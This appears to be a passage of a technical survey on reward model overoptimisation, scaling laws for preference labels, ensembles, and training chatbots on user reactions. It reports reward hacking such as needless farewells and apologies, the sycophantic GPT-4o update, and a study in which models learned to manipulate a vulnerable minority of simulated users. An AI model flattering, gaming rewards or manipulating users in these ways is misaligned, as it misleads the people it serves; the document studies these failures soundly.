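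Methods without a separate reward model also have this problem, and the curve for reinforcement learning fits them too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold reward and found that the curve's formula had half the error of a quadratic fit.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, and more labels also reduced overoptimisation, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted preferences barely better than chance. Above that number, all improved with more data, the larger ones generally faster.

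The threshold of 2,000 is probably not universal. The 2019 sentiment task apparently worked with 2,500 labels, each recording a choice of one text over three others. Happiness, which a pretrained network already represents, is also a simpler quality than the overall merit of an answer to any instruction.

The KL penalty acted like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved, but at any given KL divergence the gold reward was about the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

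### The 2026 scaling law

The 2022 study had no formula for the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, meaning the largest divergence allowed, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√( min(ln M, K) )

The gain depends on both the number of labels and the budget for how far the policy may move. When one is too small, increasing the other doesn't help.

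The argument treats training as choosing from a pool of texts. Each text's true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and a share p of the texts suits any given prompt. The gain then can't exceed

s × √( 2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)) )

The part with K follows from assuming that rewards are normally distributed. If their standard deviation is s, raising the average reward by g takes at least g²/(2s²) nats. A budget of 2 nats therefore allows a gain of at most 2 standard deviations, and doubling that gain takes at least 8 nats.

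The part with M comes from counting texts. M comparisons involve at most 2M different texts, and about 2pM of these suit the prompt. The labels carry no information about any other text, so the policy can at best pick the best of those 2pM. The best of 10 random draws is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, rising to 2.5 for 100 draws, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000, with each tenfold increase adding less than the one before.

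A policy can provably come close to this limit. The proof takes about √(2M) texts and compares every pair once, which uses up the M comparisons and ranks all the texts. Since the logarithm of √M is half that of M, the gain is smaller than the upper limit by a factor of at most about √2 when the budgets are large. With noisy labels, the proof ranks each text by the share of its comparisons that it wins. The same law holds, but it takes more comparisons to average out the noise.

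A reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the gold standard. A 4-billion-parameter language model generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers split each prompt's responses into 300 pairs. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, in one pass over the labels. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they used the proxies to pick the best of n responses and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. They also tried reweighting the 8,192 responses with the formula for the optimal policy.

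For the smallest proxy with clean labels and best-of-n, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the gains, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. The pattern held when the researchers drew labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them, though the fits were slightly looser, at 95% to 96%. They ran the largest proxy only with clean labels, where the fit was 97%.

These results are strong evidence that the benefit of extra labels grows roughly logarithmically, but weaker evidence that it follows √(ln M) rather than ln M. In the first test, ln M explained 99.0%, and it did slightly better than √(ln M) for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. Statistical tests favoured √(ln M) for the two larger proxies with clean labels.

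The law makes additional labels look like a poor investment:

| Comparisons | ln M | √(ln M) | Increase over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8.52 | 2.92 | |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 3.03 | 4% |
| 20,000 | 9.90 | 3.15 | 8% |
| 50,000 | 10.82 | 3.29 | 13% |
| 300,000 | 12.61 | 3.55 | 22% |

An 8% increase agrees with the 2019 result, in which labelers couldn't tell a policy trained on 20,000 labels from one trained on 5,000. But the percentages describe √(ln M), and the gain itself may grow faster, because the fitted curves have the form a + b√(ln M), where the constant a is also fitted. If the gain were zero at 600 comparisons, for example, going from 5,000 to 10,000 would increase it by 30%. The 4% is therefore best read as a sign of how slowly the curve rises.

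The experiments used no human labels and trained no policies. They selected or reweighted responses that a language model had already written, so they couldn't produce anything as strange as the gibberish from 2019. The simulated errors were random and didn't include mistakes that all labelers tend to make. About a third of the prompts concerned programming, and only 7% concerned creative writing. The number of prompts grew with the number of labels, from 2 to 1,000, so part of the measured benefit may come from more varied prompts.

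### Matching the KL budget to the labels

By this law, developers should set K at about ln(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the labels unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. With 5,000 comparisons, K should be about 8.5 nats if every labelled text is relevant to every prompt, 6.2 if a tenth are, and 3.9 if a hundredth are. Nobody knows p for a real task. It may be fairly high for sentiment, since smiles and rescues are happy in most stories.

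The rule is more useful for changes in the label budget. If the number of labels doubles, the rule allows only another ln 2 nats, or about 0.7, whatever p is. For best-of-n, that means drawing about twice as many samples. A developer could use human checks to find where quality peaks with 5,000 labels, then add 0.7 nats each time the number of labels doubles.

The absolute figures shouldn't be applied to reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, so the 10 nats in the 2019 sentiment task probably allowed less optimisation than 10 nats of best-of-n would have.

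A strong KL penalty also prevents some real improvement. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), with 25% of the labels wrong, a single reward model needed a KL penalty weight of 0.2 to avoid overoptimisation. At that weight, the policy's final gold reward was noticeably lower than the best methods achieved.

### Ensembles

Another remedy is to train several reward models and distrust scores on which they disagree. Coste and colleagues trained five models on the same labels, each with a different random starting point for the last layer and a different order of the data. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

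Suppose the five models score a text 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 6.0, perhaps because one of them has memorised a mistaken label. All five score another text 2.5.

| Rule | Text with one very high score | Text with equal scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.84 | 2.50 |
| Lowest score | 1.90 | 2.50 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.59 | 2.50 |

The mean still prefers the text with the suspicious score, while the two cautious rules prefer the other one.

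The experiments used 46,000 comparisons, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters and a policy with 1.4 billion. In best-of-n sampling, the ensembles improved the final gold reward over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with a quarter of the labels flipped. With noisy labels, using the mean still led to overoptimisation, while using either of the two cautious rules prevented it. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a KL penalty to stop it. A penalty weight of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, was enough and didn't noticeably reduce performance.

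Training the reward models for five passes over their labels gave them more opportunity to memorise flipped labels than one pass would have. The 75% figure may therefore overstate how much an ensemble would help a developer who already stops training early.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles work better when their members come from different pretraining runs than when they share one. Such ensembles take a lot of compute, because each member needs its own pretrained network. Taking the lowest of five scores also requires a common zero point, which Bradley-Terry scores lack. To fix this, the researchers added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which keeps their average close to zero.

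Some failures remained even with their best ensembles. Summaries became too short when rewarded for factual accuracy and too long when rewarded for overall quality, and chatbots overused formulaic answer formats. In each case, all members of the ensemble made similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a large ensemble removes independent errors, but the policy converges to the one that is best for the members' shared bias. Five sentiment reward models that all overrate smiles would agree, so no rule based on disagreement would lower the score.

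### Reweighting old labels

Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model during policy training without collecting new labels. They give more weight to comparisons of texts that the current policy is likely to write. For each text in a pair, they divide its probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model, then multiply the two ratios to get the pair's weight. If the policy is four times as likely as the reference model to write the chosen text and half as likely to write the rejected one, the weight is 4 × 0.5 = 2.

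On summaries of Reddit posts, a policy with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time after three rounds, versus 62.9% for ordinary PPO. A gold reward model determined the wins, and the figures are averages over three runs. The gains on a chatbot task were only about 3 points.

The weights themselves may have contributed little. Probability ratios for whole texts can be enormous, which would let a few pairs dominate training, so the researchers raised the weights to the power of 0.001. This turns a ratio of 22,000 into 1.01, which means the new reward model was trained on almost the same data as the old one.

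The method also changes the KL penalty, which after each round measures the distance from the latest policy instead of the original language model. In a separate run, the researchers tested how much this change achieves alone:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the penalty measured from the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

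Moving the reference point brought most of the improvement. Weakening the ordinary penalty did not match the full method, so extra freedom to move does not explain all of the benefit. But each figure comes from a single run, so the 1.1-point difference between the second and third rows is hard to interpret.

With fewer labels, the method still improved on PPO, but DPO and a weighted version of DPO did better. That matters for anyone with only a few thousand sentiment labels. Reweighting also can't help with texts that are missing from the data. If no labelled continuation has a smile in every sentence, there is no comparison to give more weight to.

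### Reward models that change with the policy

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update the reward model after every step of policy training. Their reward model receives the policy's internal activations as well as the text, so its scores can change as the policy changes. To save computation, they train only its last layer and a small module that reads the activations.

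The updates need no human labels. For each prompt, the policy writes several responses, and the reward model is trained to prefer the one it scored highest over the one it scored lowest. An extra term in the loss widens the gaps between scores, which would otherwise shrink as the policy's responses become more alike.

This raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, from 30.2% to 38.2%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 72.3% to 78.6%, and to 77.4% when it was paired with a smaller Qwen policy. Adding the activations without training the new module made both policies worse.

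A reward model can, surprisingly, become more accurate by training on its own choices. Huang and colleagues attribute this to information in the policy's activations, and replacing those activations with random noise removed the benefit. But the test used existing responses, so it doesn't show that the scores stayed accurate for the unusual texts a policy writes late in training.

The paper also describes a failure closely related to sentiment, in which an ordinary reward model learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy produced more and more such responses, and training collapsed. Apologies often accompany polite and careful answers, so labelers may well have preferred many responses that contained one. Self-labelling might not correct this error. If the apologetic response already scores highest, it becomes the preferred response in the next training pair,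 and the update could raise its score further.

New human labels on the policy's own text could contradict the error directly. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their curve for reinforcement learning. If developers cover a distance d in k equal rounds and train a new reward model on fresh labels before each, the gold reward rises by

b × d × ln k

If b is 0.3 and d is 6, four rounds would add 2.5 points. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The researchers expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short. The formula also predicts little benefit when b or d is small, which fits the 2019 sentiment task, where labels collected during training didn't help.

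## User reactions as sentiment labels in deployed chatbots

Paying people for fresh labels on a policy's own text is expensive, but users of a deployed chatbot provide them for free when they react to its replies with hearts and thumbs. However, users choose which replies to judge, and they judge very few. They may leave a heart because an answer was correct or to end a chat politely. Training usually counts every reply without a reaction as a negative example.

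### Replies without a reaction

When only one reply in a thousand gets a heart, a missing heart is almost no evidence that the user was dissatisfied. If users are satisfied with 60% of replies and give hearts only to those, a missing heart lowers the chance that the user was satisfied from 60% to 59.96%.

A classifier can still learn from such data, because some kinds of reply earn hearts more often than others. What it learns is a product:

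chance of a heart = chance that the user is satisfied × chance that a satisfied user reacts

Suppose a correct answer about tax satisfies 90% of users, and one in 2,000 satisfied users leaves a heart. A warm farewell satisfies only 60%, but one in 200 satisfied users leaves a heart. The farewell is then nearly seven times as likely to get a heart (0.3% against 0.045%), so a perfect predictor of hearts would score the farewell higher.

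In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to separate whether users are satisfied from how readily they react, training a network to estimate each. They count a reply that gets no reaction as partly positive and partly negative, based on how likely it is that the user was satisfied but stayed silent. If the networks estimate a 60% chance of satisfaction and a 50% chance that a satisfied user would react, the reply counts as 43% positive and 57% negative. On UltraFeedback, this reward model explained 52% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 15% for one that treated silence as negative and 48% for the best older method.

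However, the researchers simulated the reactions by hiding some of the positive labels in ordinary datasets. Even in their hardest test, a tenth of the satisfied users reacted, a far larger share than the real users who leave hearts. Reactions alone also can't show which network is estimating satisfaction, because swapping the two networks' estimates leaves their product unchanged. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the networks already separate satisfaction correctly from the tendency to react. A developer would probably need outside evidence, such as asking a random sample of users whether a reply had helped.

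### Meta's heart predictor

Han and colleagues chose hearts after comparing several signals with retention, meaning whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first visit. When the share of first-day replies with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher. For the same difference in share, the odds were 5% higher for thumbs up and 7% lower for thumbs down. The analysis controlled for first-day usage, but it doesn't show that earning more hearts would improve retention, because people who already like a product may both leave hearts and come back.

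The researchers built their reward model from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. It reads up to ten turns of conversation and estimates the probability that the latest reply will get a heart. Users give a heart to about one reply in 1,000, so collecting the 100,000 hearts in the training data would take about 100 million replies.

Users react to single replies instead of choosing between two replies to the same prompt, so a heart reaction may reflect an earlier reply or just a cheerful user. To test how much the lack of pairs matters, Han and colleagues took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, kept one response from each pair, and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these examples was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better response than one trained on the pairs.

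Given one reply that received a heart and one that didn't, both from conversations later than its training data, the heart model scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. The researchers also used it to score the replies of ten chatbot versions to 10,000 fixed prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes Meta measured in how often users gave hearts when they tried those versions. This lets a company spot a version that users will like less before releasing it.

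But the model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because people rarely react to a refusal with a heart. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, so the researchers left the data mostly as it was and relied on a separate safety reward.

### The live test

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness score and 0.3 on a safety score, and they differed only in the weight on the heart score. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

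| | No heart reward | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | About 1,000 | About 1,097 | About 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is solid, but the 9.7% increase is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 19% and is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent. Meta assigned users rather than individual prompts to each version, and a single user can leave many heart reactions.

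The paper reports helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little because scores learned from comparisons have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would turn the same losses into 0.6% and 2%. The differences in score are more informative. If these are plain Bradley-Terry scores, a gap of 0.25 means that the version without a heart reward would win about 56% of comparisons with the version that weighted it most heavily, a noticeable but not drastic loss.

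The most visible change was in tone, with more cheerful replies and more exclamation marks. Average reply length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both versions with a heart reward ended their replies with about half as many follow-up questions.

At the higher weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it wished the user well and said "bye" each time. Han and colleagues found no such repetition at the lower weight, but in one of their samples from that version, the chatbot answered a greeting by saying how nice it was to chat.

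### Why an accurate predictor led to farewells

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart reaction. People often leave a heart at the end of a good conversation, which is also when a chatbot says goodbye. The good conversation probably caused both. Training still rewarded the policy for saying "bye", a typical spurious feature.

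The 0.95 correlation couldn't have revealed this because none of those ten versions had been trained directly on hearts. Their training hadn't particularly encouraged them to say goodbye in the middle of a chat, so a farewell was a reliable sign of a happy user. It stopped being reliable once a policy could earn reward by adding farewells.

The farewells explain little of the increase in hearts. Even if "bye" doubled a reply's chance of getting a heart, the rise in replies containing it from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the total. Most of the 28% increase presumably came from the warmer tone. People did react more often, much as the reward model predicted, but a heart was an incomplete measure of a good reply.

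### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version soon proved sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

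OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The company's longer account of 2 May describes what it did in more detail, but is more cautious about what caused the sycophancy.

OpenAI reported that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because users had reacted well.

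OpenAI says the combined changes "may have played a part" in the sycophancy. It believes they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Neither account describes a training run without the thumbs signal, which would have been the obvious way to test its effect. It's also unclear how new the signal was, because the April account describes thumbs data as a normal part of training.

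To illustrate the suspected mechanism, suppose the main reward scores a flattering reply 1 point lower than an honest one, while the thumbs reward scores it 2 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering reply scores 0.4 points lower overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.2 points higher, although neither reward has changed. The thumbs data probably contributed, especially given Meta's results, but people who call this OpenAI's finding are claiming more than OpenAI did.

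Average reactions can also hide harm to a small group. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes language models trained on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A live test that reports one approval rate for all users would probably miss this.

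### How much people prefer agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether human labels were a source of sycophancy. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF on 23 features, then used regression on those comparisons to predict which response people had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features, though no feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful responses.

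The researchers then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. For 95% of them, the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, scored a flattering response above a correction. The comparison was uneven because the corrections gave no explanation, while the flattering responses were the best of 4,096 drafts according to a similar reward model. When the correction explained the mistake, the reward model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the flattering response higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging somebody else's mistake, and a user who holds the mistaken belief is presumably easier to flatter.

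Training on human preferences doesn't always make sycophancy worse. Sharma and colleagues measured three kinds of sycophancy. Using Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses reduced two of them, but two kinds increased during reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so earlier training must have contributed too.

Agreement is appropriate when the user is right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates valid claims from invalid ones in three sets of human preferences. The table shows, in percentage points, how often people preferred the more agreeable response minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

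| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of users | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for agreement is modest, and much of it is justified. But Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured agreement when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. This matters for anyone training on heart reactions, because these voters most resemble the people who react to a chatbot's replies.

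This fits a conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) that rewards become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. That person may prefer the response that matches their own belief. But the three datasets differ in many other ways, and for contested factual claims the preference for agreement was slightly stronger in HH-RLHF than in Chatbot Arena. A proper test would have both the prompt's author and a stranger judge the same responses.

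### How optimisation amplifies flattery

Shapira and colleagues also show when training makes flattery more common. The optimal policy reweights replies by e^(r/β), so the model agrees with a false claim more often if the average of e^(r/β) is higher among replies that agree with the claim than among replies that correct it.

The average score alone can be misleading. Suppose the reference model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time and corrects it the other 80%. All corrections score 0. One in ten of the agreeing replies is charming and scores 5, while the rest score −1. Agreeing replies average −0.4, so the reward seems to favour honesty. With a β of 10, the optimal policy agrees slightly less than the reference model, 19.7% of the time. With a β of 2, it agrees 31% of the time, and with a β of 1, 79%, nearly always with the charming kind of reply. A trial run with a high β could therefore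 look safe even though training with a lower β would produce a sycophantic model.

To see how often reward models favour flattery, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user for each question. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling with the same reward models increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

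Using a language model instead of people as the judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from a judge whose instructions stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. The trained model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained on scores from a judge whose instructions played these values down. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause flattery. Randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

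### The mood of the next message

Users also express approval without pressing a button. Someone who writes "oh thanks, that's so kind" has effectively labelled the previous reply as positive. This signal is available whenever the user writes back, so it is far more common than hearts.

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies. They then trained new chatbots on these stored conversations, with a KL penalty. One version got its reward from the sentiment of the user's messages, and others from upvotes and downvotes, laughter (the number of "ha"s), conversation length or asking questions.

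In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020), Jaques, Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 45,000 pairs. In both studies, people talked to the chatbots and rated them on five seven-point scales, for a total score of 5 to 35.

| Source of the reward | Total rating, 2019 | Total rating, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of the user's messages | 15.4 | 14.4 |
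| Users' votes | 13.0 | 14.5 |
| Asking questions | 14.7 | 14.1 |
| Avoiding repetition | Not reported | 15.5 |
| Sentiment of the chatbot's own replies | Not reported | 12.1 |
| No reinforcement learning | Not reported | 16.0 |

In the 2019 results, user sentiment had the highest rating of the eight rewards tested separately. The researchers argued that people vote too rarely for votes to be useful. At Meta's rate of one heart per thousand replies, their whole dataset would have contained about 14 hearts. In 2020, however, user sentiment did no better than votes overall, and every trained chatbot had a lower average rating than the untrained model. Most of these differences are within the margins of error, which are around 2 points. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the small dataset led the trained chatbots to repeat whatever users had responded well to before.

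The 2020 study also compared rewarding a chatbot for its own cheerfulness with rewarding it for the user's. The chatbot trained on its own sentiment got the lowest rating of all. It could earn that reward just by using happy words, whereas a reward based on the user's sentiment depends on how a person responds. Rewarding user sentiment still gives a chatbot an incentive to please, however. In the 2019 study, every chatbot trained on the combined user signals became more polite, cheerful and supportive.

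The user's next message is also a noisy label. A user who has just described a bereavement will probably sound sad even after a good reply, and one who learns that their tax return is wrong may be annoyed by a correct answer. The 2019 study tried rewarding a change from negative to positive sentiment, which partly accounts for the user's initial mood, but that chatbot's total rating was only 13.6.

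More recent work usually combines this signal with others. For example, *RLHF Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Alignment with Implicit User Feedback* (2025) trains a recommendation chatbot on a reward that combines changes in users' sentiment with engagement and consistency of meaning. It reports better recommendations on two benchmark datasets, but those can't show whether the chatbot would serve live users better. Han and colleagues list the sentiment of the next message as another signal companies could use in place of hearts, but they didn't test it.

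### Using reactions more safely

Despite these problems, user reactions are valuable because they come from the people the chatbot is meant to serve, and in larger numbers than any labeling contract could provide. They can also reveal complaints that paid labelers wouldn't think of. Meta's results show that a reward model can predict user reactions before a release.

The risk depends heavily on how developers use the score. Han and colleagues recommend using it to check new versions, alongside separate checks for helpfulness, factuality and safety. This applies much less optimization pressure than training a policy to raise the score. But such a check can still fail, as it did when OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o partly because test users had reacted well.

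Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart score in training only when the helpfulness score is high. Suppose a helpful answer scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for hearts, while a needless farewell scores 0.5 and 5. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for hearts, the farewell scores higher overall, 1.85 to 1.7. If hearts count only when helpfulness is at least 1, the farewell's total drops to 0.35, while the answer's stays at 1.7.

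The researchers left this idea for future work. Helpfulness scores may not be comparable across prompts, so a single threshold could be too strict for one prompt and too lenient for another. A better condition would require each reply to be at least as helpful as the reference model's typical reply to the same prompt. Neither version would stop flattery if the helpfulness model has learned to reward agreement.

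Shapira and colleagues propose reducing flattery by subtracting a fixed penalty from the score of every reply that agrees with a user's false claim. The smallest sufficient penalty is β times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two averages of e^(r/β). In the example with the charming replies and a β of 2, it is about 1.1 points and would bring agreement back to 20%. They haven't tested this minimal penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-n sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

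Agreement with a false claim is hard to recognise. A reply can endorse a claim by what it leaves out, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to endorse claims this way. Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler method. Before scoring, they added an exchange to the start of the conversation in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. Claude 2's reward model then selected less sycophantic responses, though on the misconceptions it still did much worse than a perfect judge would have.

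Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead suggest checking how often a dataset rewards agreement with valid and invalid claims, then reweighting the examples so that training doesn't favour agreement when the user needs correcting. Applying this to heart reactions would mean judging whether users were right in a large number of private conversations, which is much more work than counting reactions.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good. Long-term satisfaction is an appealing target because a flattering reply may please someone today but mislead them for months. However, Han and colleagues warn that retention is much harder to predict from individual replies than heart reactions are. Retention is also an imperfect measure of benefit,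 since some people may keep coming back because the chatbot flatters them.
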